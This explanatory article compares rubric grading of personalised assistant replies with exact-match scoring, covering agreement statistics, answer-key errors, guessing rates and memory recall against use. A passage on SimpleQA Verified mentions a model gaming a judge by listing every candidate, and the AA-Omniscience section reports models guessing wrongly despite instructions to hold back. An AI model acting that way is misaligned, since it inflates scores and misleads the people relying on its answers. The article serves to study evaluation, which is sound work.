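# Grading personalised assistant responses with rubrics, compared with exact-match scoring of factual answers

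## Fixed answers, rubrics and the measures used to compare them

Many AI assistants now keep a user history, made up of past conversations, stated preferences and other records they can use to learn about a person. Researchers and developers test how well an assistant uses that history by sending it requests and grading its replies. When a request has one correct answer, they can store that answer in advance and compare the reply with it. When many replies would be good, they can write a rubric, a list of criteria for what a good reply should and should not contain, and check the reply against each criterion.

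An invented user called Ines told her assistant long ago that she is vegetarian and allergic to peanuts. In the spring she mentioned that she had started eating fish but still ate no meat. This week she wrote that her sister is coming to dinner on Friday.

If Ines asks "What am I allergic to?", the one right answer is "peanuts". An evaluator can write it down before the assistant responds. Evaluators call this stored answer the reference answer.

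If she asks "Suggest something for Friday", there are hundreds of right answers, including baked trout and mushroom risotto, so nobody can write down a single correct one. Some replies are clearly bad, though. Noodles in peanut sauce could put Ines in hospital, and roast chicken is no use to someone who doesn't eat meat. A less obvious failure is a reply that begins "Since you're a vegetarian" and rules out fish. It may still suggest a decent lentil curry, but it relies on information that stopped being true in the spring. The request doesn't mention peanuts, fish or the sister, so the assistant has to bring all of that in from the history.

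Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Assistant, Many Memories*, a test of assistants that serve group chats, call a question like the one about the allergy "memory recall" and a request like the one about Friday "memory use". They grade memory use with a rubric because the relevant memories constrain a good reply "without determining a single output". A rubric for Ines's Friday request might look like this:

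1. The reply proposes at least one specific dish, and not only a cuisine or a type of food.
2. The main dish contains no meat. Fish is fine.
3. The reply plans for two people, Ines and her sister.
4. Penalty: the reply treats Ines as a vegetarian who does not eat fish.
5. Hard check: no suggested dish contains peanuts.

A grader judges each line as a separate criterion. A reply earns credit for meeting lines 1 to 3. Line 4 is a penalty criterion, so a reply loses points if it has the fault described there. Line 5 is a hard check, so a reply that includes peanuts fails outright, however good the rest is. Evaluators usually assign points to the lines and combine them into one score.

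Choosing these five lines took far more decisions than storing "peanuts" as the answer to the allergy question, and another evaluator would have chosen somewhat different ones. The rubric has no line about cost or cooking time, or about what the sister eats, which Ines has never mentioned. A reply that only asks whether the sister likes fish would fail line 1, although Ines might well welcome the question.

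### From comparing strings to rating a whole reply

Grading methods range from literally comparing two pieces of text to giving the whole reply a single rating. Matching against a fixed answer and grading with a rubric each cover part of that range.

| Method | What the evaluator prepares | What the grader has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| String comparison | The stored text "peanuts" | Whether the two texts are the same |
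| Comparison of meaning | The fact that Ines is allergic to peanuts | Whether the reply states that fact, in any wording |
| Rubric for one request | The five lines above | Whether the reply meets each line |
| Overall rating | A general instruction, such as "rate this reply from 1 to 10" | How good the reply is |

Exact match, the strictest method, counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the stored answer after simple clean-up of the text. *Standard Scorers*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes several looser versions built into Inspect, the institute's evaluation software. One requires the whole output to match the stored answer. Another looks for the stored answer at a set position, by default the end of the reply. A third accepts the reply if the stored answer occurs anywhere in it, so if the stored answer is "peanuts", it would correctly accept "You are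 allergic to peanuts" but also wrongly accept "You are not allergic to peanuts".

Inspect can also give partial credit for shared words using F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the reply's words that also occur in the stored answer, and recall is the share of the stored answer's words that also occur in the reply. If the reply is "You are allergic to peanuts" and the stored answer is "peanuts", precision is 1/5, or 0.2, and recall is 1, so F1 is 2 × 0.2 × 1 / (0.2 + 1), or about 0.33.

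All of these methods compare characters or words. To compare meanings, an evaluator needs a person or a judge model, which is a language model that compares a reply with a reference answer or applies a rubric to it. "You react badly to groundnuts" shares no word with "peanuts", but a competent judge would accept it. Inspect has a scorer that uses a second model to check whether the reply contains a stated fact, and AISI recommends it for output too complex for string matching. Hu and colleagues also use a judge model to grade memory recall. They store a set of reference facts for each question, and the model checks whether the reply recovers each one, allowing for paraphrase.

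*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which describes software for grading with rubrics, distinguishes analytic rubrics from holistic ones. With an analytic rubric, such as the one for Friday below, the grader scores each criterion independently. With a holistic rubric, the grader may consider several qualities but gives one overall score. An analytic criterion is often binary, met or not met, but it can also have a few ordered levels. For example, "How practical is this dish on a weeknight?" could be scored from 1 to 3.

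One reason to score criteria separately is the halo effect. A grader who enjoys a warm, well-written reply may be lenient about its contents, and one who dislikes the tone may mark everything down. Rao and Callison-Burch's software therefore sends each criterion to the judge model in a separate call. Separate verdicts are also easier to act on, because a single score of 4 out of 10 for Ines's assistant wouldn't show whether the problem was the peanuts or the writing.

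An overall rating needs the least preparation and can reward strengths that no one thought to list, but the grader has to decide both what matters and how much. With a rubric, the evaluator decides which features matter, and the grader judges whether the reply has them. With exact match, the evaluator decides what counts as correct before any reply exists, and applying the rule takes no judgement.

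### Who or what does the grading

The form of the answer key and the kind of grader are separate choices. Exact match runs as code, but a judge model can also grade against a fixed answer, as in the groundnut example. Code can check some rubric criteria too, such as whether a reply stays under 200 words or whether an ingredient list contains "peanut". A person can apply any of the methods, at greater expense.

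AISI's *Model Grading*, another page of the Inspect documentation, gives two examples that use the same scorer. In one, the judge model receives the criterion that the answer should name Paris as the capital of France, which is effectively a fixed answer. In the other, the judge decides whether a reply reinforces a user's mistaken belief, and the evaluator stores no answer for any individual question. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, likewise lists both rubric scoring and comparison with a reference under model-based graders, though it puts string matching under code-based ones.

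Suppose an assistant scores 90% on factual questions graded by string matching and 60% on open requests graded by a judge model with rubrics. The gap could come from differences in the tasks, the answer keys or the graders. Hu and colleagues use a judge model for both, which removes the difference between grading by code and grading by model, but the two scores still measure different things.

Anthropic describes code-based graders as fast, cheap and reproducible, but says they can wrongly reject a valid reply that departs from the expected pattern. Model-based graders can handle open-ended replies, but their results can vary from run to run, and Anthropic advises checking them against human graders.

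### Reliability and validity

Reliability is whether repeated grading gives the same result. Validity is whether the result measures what it is meant to measure.

Reliability can mean that one grader repeats its own verdicts, or that different graders reach the same ones. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, use the term "test–retest reliability" for a judge model's agreement with itself when it grades the same items again. They treat it as necessary but not sufficient for a good judge. For example, if a judge always prefers the first of two replies it reads, its verdicts will be perfectly repeatable as long as the order stays the same, but they will carry no information about the replies.

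The rubric can be at fault as well as the grader. Suppose the only criterion for Ines's dinner were "The reply mentions her peanut allergy". Two careful graders would almost always agree on whether a reply met it. But "I know you're allergic to peanuts, so here is a mild satay sauce" would pass even if the sauce contained peanuts, and a recipe for baked trout that didn't mention the allergy would fail. Rao and Callison-Burch write that "consistency cannot establish construct validity", which is the degree to which a score tracks the quality it stands for.

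Exact-match scoring is reliable because the same program always gives the same verdict on the same text. Its validity depends on whether the stored answer is right and whether identical wording is a fair test of correctness. People who use a rubric need to show that graders apply it consistently, and then that replies with high scores are better for the person who asked.

Reliability is necessary for validity but does not guarantee it. A grader whose verdicts are nearly random cannot measure anything, so researchers usually measure agreement first.

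### Measuring agreement

Agreement is how often two graders give the same verdict. Suppose two people apply rubrics to a batch of replies and each gives 100 verdicts, one per criterion. Each of them marks 80 criteria as met, but not quite the same 80:

| | Grader B: met | Grader B: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader A: met** | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| **Grader A: not met** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

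Two graders mark the same 100 criteria. They agree that 70 are met and 10 are not, so their percentage agreement is 80%.

That level of agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because each grader says "met" 80% of the time and they would often agree even without reading the replies. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would say "met" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and "not met" with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so they would agree by chance with probability 0.68.

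Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p for the observed agreement and pₑ for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (p − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375

The graders agreed 12 percentage points more often than chance predicts, out of a possible 32. Kappa is 1 when two graders agree on everything, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that.

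The statistician Martin Bland, in *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, works through the same numbers with the labels swapped and adds a third grader who always gives the same verdict. Here, that grader would mark all 100 criteria as met without looking, and would also agree with grader A on 80 of them. The agreement expected by chance is also 0.80, so kappa is 0. The careless grader looks as good as grader B on percentage agreement, but kappa distinguishes them.

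Bland gives a rule of thumb for kappa that labels values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "good", so 0.375 would be fair. Bland treats these labels as only a rough guide, because what counts as good enough depends on the use.

Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is, which makes it awkward to use with rubrics. Suppose two graders are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 82% of verdicts, whatever the criterion. On a criterion that half of all replies meet, their kappa is 0.64. On a penalty criterion for a fault found in one reply in twenty, it drops to about 0.25, though the graders are just as accurate. A low kappa on a rare fault may therefore be poor evidence of careless grading, so it helps to look at percentage agreement alongside kappa.

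For criteria with ordered levels, plain kappa counts a disagreement between scores of 1 and 2 the same as one between 1 and 3. The University of York course notes *Measurement in Health and Disease* describe weighted kappa, which counts larger disagreements more heavily.

Exact-match scoring usually compares a reply to a stored string, but Norman and colleagues use "exact match" for percentage agreement, the share of items on which a judge model's verdict is the same as a human's.

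Two more measures come up often:

- **Krippendorff's alpha** is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, as set out by Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*; it works for any number of graders, for ordered scales and when some verdicts are missing.
- **Macro F1** treats one set of verdicts as the standard, often a human majority, and averages the F1 for "met" with the F1 for "not met", as Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, do. With grader A as the standard, grader B scores 0.875 on "met" and 0.5 on "not met", so macro F1 is about 0.69.

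## How exact-match scoring works and where it errs

Before comparing a reply with the stored answer, an exact-match program usually converts both to lower case and removes punctuation, extra spaces and the words "a", "an" and "the". If the evaluator stored several answers, matching any one of them is enough. A match scores 1 and anything else scores 0, and the assistant's score is the average over all questions.

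After this clean-up, "Peanuts." and "the peanuts" both become "peanuts", which matches the stored answer about Ines's allergy. Occasionally the clean-up makes a wrong answer match. For example, it turns "3.5" into "35", so a reply of 35 would match a stored answer of 3.5. But exact match errs far more often by rejecting correct answers.

Token-overlap F1, which gives partial credit for shared words, is more forgiving. Written without precision and recall, its formula is:

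F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the reply + words in the stored answer)

If there are several stored answers, the program keeps the highest score. Here are four possible replies to Ines's question "What am I allergic to?" The only stored answer is "peanuts", and she has no other allergies.

| Reply | Is it right? | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Peanuts." | Yes | 1 | 2 × 1 / (1 + 1) = 1 |
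| "Peanut" | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| "You told me you're allergic to peanuts." | Yes | 0 | 2 × 1 / (7 + 1) = 0.25 |
| "Peanuts and shellfish" | No | 0 | 2 × 1 / (3 + 1) = 0.5 |

The wordy third reply is a typical false negative, a right answer that the program marks wrong. Its F1 score is above zero but only half that of the reply with the invented shellfish allergy, because the formula penalises extra words whether or not they are true. If an assistant's replies were split equally among these four types, 75% would be right, but its exact-match score would be 25% and its average F1 about 0.44.

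Storing "peanut" as a second answer would let the second reply match. The third reply is harder to fix this way, because nobody can list every sentence that might contain the right word.

### Why benchmarks moved to judge models

Exact match works well enough for systems that output a bare phrase, but chat models tend to answer in sentences, and some repeat part of the question first. Ho, Boudin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how much this matters in extractive question answering, where the model reads a passage and the answer is usually a phrase from it.

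One study used 4,193 questions from four datasets. Quoref tests whether a model can work out who or what a word such as "she" refers to. DROP requires reasoning with numbers, and HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA require several steps of reasoning. Eight open-weight models, all now old, answered the questions. Three other models each read the question, the passage, the stored answer and the reply, then marked the reply correct or incorrect.

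Two of the researchers then graded the replies to 200 sampled questions by hand. They discarded 39 questions because the stored answer was wrong, leaving 161 questions and 1,288 replies. The correlations below compare each scoring method with the human verdicts, averaged over the eight models. A correlation of 1 means the verdicts always match, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Scoring method | Average correlation with human verdicts |
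|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.17 |
| Token F1, with 0.5 as the cut-off for "correct" | 0.36 |
| Judge: Mistral 7B | 0.65 |
| Judge: Llama 3.3 70B | 0.75 |
| Judge: Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.85 |

In one example the stored answer was "EPA" and the model replied "Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)". Exact match scores this 0 and F1 scores it 2 × 1 / (4 + 1) = 0.4, which is below the cut-off, but the judge accepted it.

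Exact match can rank models in the wrong order because it marks some down more than others. On DROP, it largely measured how briefly each model replied. Gemma 2 9B scored 40.4% and the much larger Qwen 2 72B scored 13.9%, yet all three judges put Qwen 2 72B ahead, by 4.5 to 9.8 points.

The figure of 0.17 depends on how wordy these particular models were, so it isn't a fixed property of exact match. Only one person graded each reply, so there is no measure of how well the human graders agreed with each other.

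The best judge's agreement with the human verdicts also varied by answer type, with a correlation of 0.90 for numbers but only 0.35 for jobs. When asked which profession two people shared, one model replied with "actor" and four other occupations. The stored answer was "actor". The human grader rejected the reply, but the judge accepted it.

Some judge models favour their own output, so Ho and colleagues looked for cases where a model accepted its own answer and six other judges all rejected it. This happened in fewer than 1% of the replies that had failed exact match for three of the four models they checked, and in about 6% for the smallest Llama model. They think a clearly stated reference answer leaves less room for this bias. Judges that apply rubrics often have no such answer.

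They also suggest running exact match first and sending only the mismatches to the judge, which reduces the number of replies it grades. In their tests, this gave nearly the same scores as judging every reply.

### What a good answer key costs

Nearly a fifth of the questions that Ho and colleagues sampled had a wrong stored answer, and a judge model grading against a wrong answer will mark correct replies as wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) describes a more careful attempt to build an answer key, for 4,326 short factual questions.

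OpenAI hired people to browse the web and write questions with answers. Each question had to have a single, indisputable answer that would not change over time. A second person answered each question without seeing the first answer, and OpenAI kept only the questions on which the two agreed. A third person then answered a random sample of 1,000 of those questions and matched the agreed answer 94.4% of the time.

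OpenAI inspected the 5.6% that didn't match. Half, or 2.8% of the sample, came from mistakes by the third person or the grader. The other 2.8% were real problems, such as ambiguous questions or contradictory websites. OpenAI therefore estimated that about 3% of the whole set was faulty. The true figure could be higher, because this check can't catch an error that all three people copied from the same web page.

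If 3% of the questions in a set are faulty, an assistant that knew every answer would score only about 97%. A one-point difference between two assistants near the top could come entirely from those questions.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, went back over the questions and found wrong answers, near-duplicates and a narrow choice of topics. For example, 119 questions asked when various Colombian municipalities were founded. They cut the set down in stages:

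| Reason for removing questions | Questions left |
|---|---|
| (Original set) | 4,326 |
| Another question used the same source page | 3,095 |
| Another question was very similar | 2,664 |
| The source's publisher restricts the use of its pages by AI companies | 1,855 |
| Too many questions had the same topic or type of answer | 1,218 |
| The question was ambiguous or its sources disagreed | 1,073 |
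| Leading models all answered it correctly | 1,000 |

Most of these questions had nothing wrong with their answers. The stage relevant to the answer key removed 145 of 1,218 questions, or 12%, as ambiguous or contradictory. That is four times OpenAI's estimate, but the two figures aren't comparable. When Haas and colleagues chose among similar questions at earlier stages, they preferred ones that three leading models had all answered incorrectly. A question with a wrong stored answer is very likely to meet that criterion, so their selection would have concentrated the errors.

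Building a hard benchmark can also select for questions with wrong answer keys. Most SimpleQA questions could enter the set only after one of two OpenAI models was marked wrong on them, and good models are reliably marked wrong when the answer key is wrong.

Haas and colleagues also changed what counted as a correct number. The original instructions to the judge model required a match to the last significant figure of the stored answer. A reply that 8,333 UN Volunteers served in 2019 was wrong because the stored figure was 8,282. The new key accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Small counts must still be exact, medium-sized quantities get a margin of about 1%, and very large ones about 5%.

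This change alone raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same 1,073 questions. It required someone to decide how far a reply could be from 8,282 and still count as correct. The score, also called F1, combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. It does not measure word overlap.

The researchers also revised the judge's instructions. To find weak spots, they had the original judge grade each reply ten times, with its output made more random, and read the replies whose grades varied most. Some of these replies added correct but unrequested details to a right answer, while others gave an approximate number or declined indirectly. The revised instructions tell the judge to grade only the part that answers the question. A reply may mention several candidates if it settles on one, but a reply that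 lists them without choosing counts as not attempted, so that a model can't improve its score by listing every candidate it can think of.

### Wrong answers, declined answers and guessing

A stored answer also lets a grader distinguish a wrong answer from an admission of not knowing. OpenAI's judge grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a SimpleQA question about which Dutch player scored in open play in a 2022 World Cup match, the stored answer is Wout Weghorst. "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, and so is a reply that names both players, even if it expresses doubt about van Dijk. "I don't know the answer to that question" is not attempted.

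Plain accuracy gives zero both to a wrong answer and to an admission of not knowing, but the difference matters for an assistant with a user history. Suppose Ines's assistant has lost the record of her allergy. If it says "I don't have that written down", it prompts her to supply the information. If it wrongly says "shellfish", she could be served food she is allergic to.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a test around this difference for the firm Artificial Analysis. Its questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models have no search tools, and their instructions are to answer only if they are confident. A judge model grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. Partly correct means accurate but not precise enough, such as "25" when the question asks for one decimal place and the stored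 answer is 24.8. Three figures come out of the counts:

- accuracy = correct / all questions
- guessing rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)
- net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

The guessing rate, which Artificial Analysis calls the "hallucination rate", is the number of wrong answers a model gave divided by the number of questions it failed to get right, including those it declined to answer. Suppose two assistants have the same accuracy, each getting 60 of 100 questions right. If one gives 30 wrong answers and declines 10 times, its guessing rate is 30/40, or 75%. If the other gives 5 wrong answers and declines 35 times, its rate is 5/40, or 12.5%.

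The answer key for this test has also needed updates. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, down from 6,000. The firm removed questions that had become too easy or that it had published, added new ones, and updated questions that were ambiguous or contained errors. It warns against comparing scores directly across the two versions.

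On the new version, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives guessing rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort setting. Only Claude Fable 5.2 is more accurate than GPT-6.2 Astra. So when one of the most knowledgeable models available in November 2026 didn't answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer more than half the time, despite instructions to hold back.

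Two slightly older models can be compared more fully using the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. It lists accuracy and net score for Claude Fable 5.1, and net score and guessing rate for Gemini 4 Carbon. The other figures are approximations calculated from the formulas, so the columns may not add up to exactly 100%.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
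| Correct | 68% | about 59% |
| Incorrect | about 22% | about 5% |
| Partly correct or not attempted | about 10% | about 37% |
| Guessing rate | about 69% | 11% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but Gemini 4 Carbon is wrong far less often. Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score adds one point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, and Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher. If the penalty were less than about half a point, Fable 5.1 would lead. The penalty should surely be more than one point for questions about allergies, and it might be zero for a pub quiz. An evaluator who has separate counts of right and wrong answers can choose a penalty to suit the use.

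Guessing can also fall without a loss of knowledge. On the older question set, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra had a guessing rate of 51%, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and was no less accurate.

The guessing rate and the net score can each mislead when read alone. A model that declined every question would have a guessing rate of 0% and a net score of 0. Jackson and colleagues point out that this net score would have ranked it fourth of the 36 models they first tested. Faulty answer keys also distort the guessing rate, and the distortion grows as models improve. If 3% of the stored answers are wrong and a model answers every question correctly, the grader marks 3% of its replies incorrect. Because the model never declined, its guessing rate is 100%.

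### What a question needs before it can have a fixed answer

Exact-match scoring needs a question with only one right answer, or a short list of right answers that someone can write out in advance. Careful wording can often achieve this. Jackson and colleagues' question-writing software started with a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Several cases would fit, so the software narrowed the question to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It dropped questions it couldn't repair.

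The answer also has to stay the same while the test is in use. OpenAI could leave out questions whose answers change. That is harder with a user history, because people change. For Ines, the answer to "Do I eat fish?" was "no" last winter and is "yes" now. An evaluator can still use the question by setting a fixed date for it and storing the answer that was true then.

Finally, different graders have to reach the same verdict on a reply. The question about a shared profession had a stored answer but failed this requirement, because the human and the judge model disagreed about whether extra occupations made the reply wrong. "What do I do for a living?" would cause the same problem for a user with two jobs, so the evaluator has to decide beforehand whether naming one of them is enough.

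"What am I allergic to?" easily meets all three conditions. "Suggest something for Friday" fails the first because it has no single right answer, and rewording can't give it one unless it becomes a multiple-choice question.

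## When a rubric is needed: recalling a fact and using it

Before choosing a grading method, an evaluator has to decide whether a request has only one right answer and whether a good reply depends on who is asking. One doesn't settle the other, so there are four kinds of request:

| | One right answer | Many good replies |
|---|---|---|
| **Same for everyone** | "What is the capital of France?" | "Write a limerick about rain" |
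| **Depends on the user** | "What am I allergic to?" | "Suggest something for Friday" |

Both requests on the right need a rubric or an overall rating. An evaluator could grade everyone's limericks with the same rubric, but the Friday request needs one written for Ines.

The wording of a request usually shows whether it has a single answer, but often doesn't show whether a good reply depends on the user.

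### Answering with and without the history

To build their test, GroupAssistBench, Hu and colleagues had a model answer each request twice, once with the earlier messages in the chat and once without. A model then compared the two replies, and the researchers kept the request only if the earlier messages added specific information that improved the reply.

Without Ines's history, a model might suggest roast chicken. With it, the model might suggest baked trout for two, so her request would be kept. "How long should I boil an egg?" would get much the same reply with or without a user's history, so it would be removed.

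Hu and colleagues started with 13,782 messages that mentioned the assistant or came just before one of its replies. Of these, 10,191 were requests, and 7,926 of those (78%) passed. Information that appeared only in the assistant's own earlier replies didn't count, because no group member had supplied it.

Some requests, such as "What am I allergic to?", can't be answered without the history but still don't need a rubric. Hu and colleagues write rubrics only for requests for help, such as a plan or a recommendation.

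The method can miss useful requests because it keeps only those where the history changes the model's reply. Suppose the model is given Ines's whole history and still suggests noodles in peanut sauce. Its two replies would look alike, and the evaluator would discard a request that could have revealed this mistake. The remaining requests may therefore be the ones where the history is most obviously relevant.

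It is also possible that any extra text helps, whoever it is about. *APeB* (2026), a benchmark for personalised agents, controls for this by giving models a history of the same length from a different user. Across 500 sampled sessions, three models did about as well with a stranger's history as with none, and substantially better with the user's own.

Recall questions need a similar check. *TransMem* (2026) reports that the wording of some multiple-choice questions in PersonaMem, a test of personal memory, reveals the right option, so a model can answer them without knowing anything about the user.

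### Two kinds of task over the same chats

GroupAssistBench, released in November 2026, contains 50 real Chinese group chats with 80,299 messages in total. The chat members used an assistant for things like planning trips and coordinating projects. The benchmark has 1,374 recall questions and 1,021 open requests based on these chats.

For each request that passed, a model listed the facts a good reply needs and dropped any that made no difference to the reply. It had to link each fact to the exact words in the chat that established it. Group members really made some of the final requests. A model wrote the others around facts from the requests that had passed, so the model-written ones don't remove the blind spot.

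In one chat, nine people planning a trip agree to leave on May 1 and later move the departure to April 30. The reference facts for a recall question asked before the change include May 1. The assistant is later asked for a reminder about booking tickets and travel costs. Under the rubric for that request, a response earns points for using the new date and counting all nine travellers, and loses points for reverting to May 1.

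The score for a recall question is the share of reference facts that a judge model finds in the reply. For an open request, it is the points earned minus penalties, divided by the points available.

Three people checked a sample of 120 items, and a majority accepted 95.8% of them as valid. They didn't check whether any needed facts were missing from the lists, because that would have meant reading the whole history each time. A reply isn't marked down for ignoring a fact that is missing from the list.

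### Good recall, poor use

Hu and colleagues tested 14 setups. The five below all use the same model, GPT-5.6-terra, and differ in how they supply the history.

| How the model gets the history | Recall | Use |
|---|---|---|
| The whole earlier chat | 0.570 | 0.431 |
| BM25, a keyword search over old messages | 0.539 | 0.370 |
| EverMemOS, a memory system that stores the chat as episodes | 0.621 | 0.247 |
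| xMemory, a memory system that stores themes, facts and episodes | 0.546 | 0.203 |
| LightMem, a memory system that compresses messages by topic | 0.227 | 0.139 |

EverMemOS recalled more than the same model given the whole chat, but it did far worse on open requests. It ranked third of the 14 setups at recalling facts and tenth at using them.

Only comparisons within a column are sound. The recall score counts facts, while the rubric score also depends on penalties and on how well the reply does the job. The tasks differ too, since 56% of the recall questions depend on a single fact, compared with 22% of the open requests. EverMemOS's rubric score (0.247) is 40% of its recall score (0.621), but this does not mean that it uses 40% of what it recalls.

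The 14 setups rank in mostly the same order on recalling facts as on using them. The published averages give a rank correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean the same order. The correlation rises to 0.92 without EverMemOS and xMemory, the two setups for which recall was a very poor guide to how well they used facts.

EverMemOS's problem is clearest on tasks that depend on a single fact, where it nearly matched the whole-chat setup on recall (0.679 against 0.685) but scored only 0.137 against 0.505 on use. This is partly because it often declined to answer, as it did in 25 of 60 sampled replies to open requests. Such a reply earns few points or none, whatever the system has stored.

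### Following 497 facts

To compare recall and use more directly, Hu and colleagues found 497 facts that a recall question asked for and that an open request in the same chat also needed. For each one, they checked whether a system stated the fact when asked and whether it used the fact in its reply to the open request. Both checks give a yes or a no, which avoids the problem of different scales.

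The six memory systems recalled but failed to use 21–27% of the facts, compared with 11–16% for models with the whole chat. EverMemOS recalled 66% of the facts and used 65% of those, so it both recalled and used about 43% of the total. The models with the whole chat used 73–85% of the facts they recalled.

A setup's rank on open requests correlated more strongly with the share of recalled facts it used (0.89) than with its recall (0.56).

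In the memory systems, 36% of the unused facts never reached the model. A memory system has to look up what is relevant, and an open request like "Suggest something for Friday" gives it fewer clues than a direct question like "What am I allergic to?" The other 64% were in the model's input, but the reply didn't use them. *We Are What We Remember* (2026), a study of long-term dialogue with characters, found a similar split. In 36 of the 100 failed replies that the researchers inspected, the needed memory hadn't reached the model.

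When a fact was in the input, memory systems used it less often for real requests from group members (30% of the time) than for requests written by a model (51%). People in a chat often don't focus their requests on the topic the memory relates to.

The figure of 21–27% is probably too high, because Hu and colleagues count a fact as used only if the reply states it. Under that rule, a recipe for baked trout wouldn't count as using Ines's peanut allergy unless it mentioned the allergy. The judge also misses some paraphrased facts.

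These problems affect every setup, so they don't obviously explain why memory systems did worse than models with the whole chat. Differences between models explain some of the gap, since the whole-chat group includes DeepSeek-V4-flash, which used 79% of the facts in its input. GPT-5.6-terra used 66% with the whole chat and about 61% with EverMemOS. That difference is small, so the refusals to answer probably account for much of EverMemOS's very low rubric score.

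### Does a recall score overstate the value of memory?

Hu and colleagues conclude that "evaluating recall alone overstates the value of memory to a group". Their results for EverMemOS support this, but other studies show that a recall score can also understate what a memory system contributes.

Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, tested 1,000 preferences of 50 invented users, each with a direct question and a request where the preference mattered. The question might be "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" and the request might be for a location and packing list for a spring picnic. A judge model compared the reply to the request with one from the same model without any memory, and passed the first reply if it took better account of the allergy. Without a history, the models answered fewer than 3% of the direct questions correctly, so guessing can't explain the recall scores.

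Claude 4.6 Sonnet, the best of the 16 systems at acting on the preferences it recalled, acted on about two-thirds of them. A high recall score would therefore overstate how well any of these systems serves its user.

With the whole history in its input, the older model GPT-4o-mini recalled about 35% of the preferences and acted on 16% of those. With Mem0, a memory system that extracts short facts from conversations, it recalled about 60% and acted on 55% of those. Recall rose by a factor of 1.7, while the share of recalled preferences that the model acted on rose by a factor of 3.3. Measuring only recall would have missed much of what Mem0 added.

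Feng and colleagues also looked at 722 cases in which the model with Mem0 recalled a preference but didn't act on it. Adding the original conversation to the input fixed 31% of them. Stating the preference outright, as in "This user has a pollen allergy", fixed another 53%. Neither change fixed the remaining 16%.

Three other studies include pairs of systems that change places between recall and use, though each measures use differently:

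- Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara (2026), in *MemUse*, took 72 moments when people using an AI diary companion referred back to an earlier conversation or tested its memory. They measured how often the reply showed any memory of the topic.
- Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SaliMory*, added requests that call for personalisation to an existing recall test. A judge model decided which replies used the user's memories well.
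- Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memorizing Who, Knowing How*, gave agents tasks in simulated applications and measured how many they completed.

| Study | System | Recall | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumida and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini with the whole history | 78.8% | 22.2% |
| | GPT-4.1-mini with Mem0 | 41.5% | 58.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Memory managed by Gemini 3 Flash | 70.9% | 6.6% |
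| | A-Mem, a system of linked notes | 61.6% | 21.9% |
| Qin and colleagues | Claude Code's built-in memory | 15.7% | 22.4% |
| | Hermes's built-in memory | 10.7% | 26.3% |

The table includes these pairs because their order reverses between the two measures, which doesn't happen for many other pairs. In the last two studies, the researchers' own system ranks first on both measures.

Sumida and colleagues also report a wider gap. With the whole history, GPT-4.1-mini answered 78.8% of the direct questions, but its replies in conversation mentioned only 7.9% of the same facts. The 7.9% figure is a poor measure of failure, because a good reply wouldn't mention every fact. In one case, the assistant had recommended five musicians, and the user planned to relax to that music. The researchers' example of an ideal reply names only one of the five.

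Newer models do better at this. Given only a summary of earlier conversations, GPT-5.5 showed memory of the topic in 53.4% of its replies, compared with 23.6% for GPT-4.1-mini.

A memory system can also make replies worse in ways that a recall question wouldn't detect. *AlpsBench* (2026) tested whether models could tell real facts about a user from hypothetical or fictional ones. The best memory system scored 0.224, while the underlying model scored 0.260 without a memory system. If Ines had once asked for a menu for a character who loves steak, a system with this weakness might start suggesting steak to her.

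### A rubric doesn't always test memory use

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memories and Beyond*, took a different approach in ReaLMem, a test published in September 2026. Seven people supplied photos and videos covering several years and added notes about what was happening and how they felt. GPT-4o turned this material into 2,508 conversations. The test has 1,629 questions at three levels:

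| Level | Example | Questions | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | The date of the user's last dinner with a friend at a certain restaurant | 1,238 | Correct or wrong against a reference answer |
| Inference | "What is my usual morning routine?" | 209 | A rubric with two scores from 1 to 5, one for covering the key points and one for accuracy |
| Prediction | Which of two places the user would enjoy more on a winter trip | 182 | Comparison of the model's ranking with the user's own |

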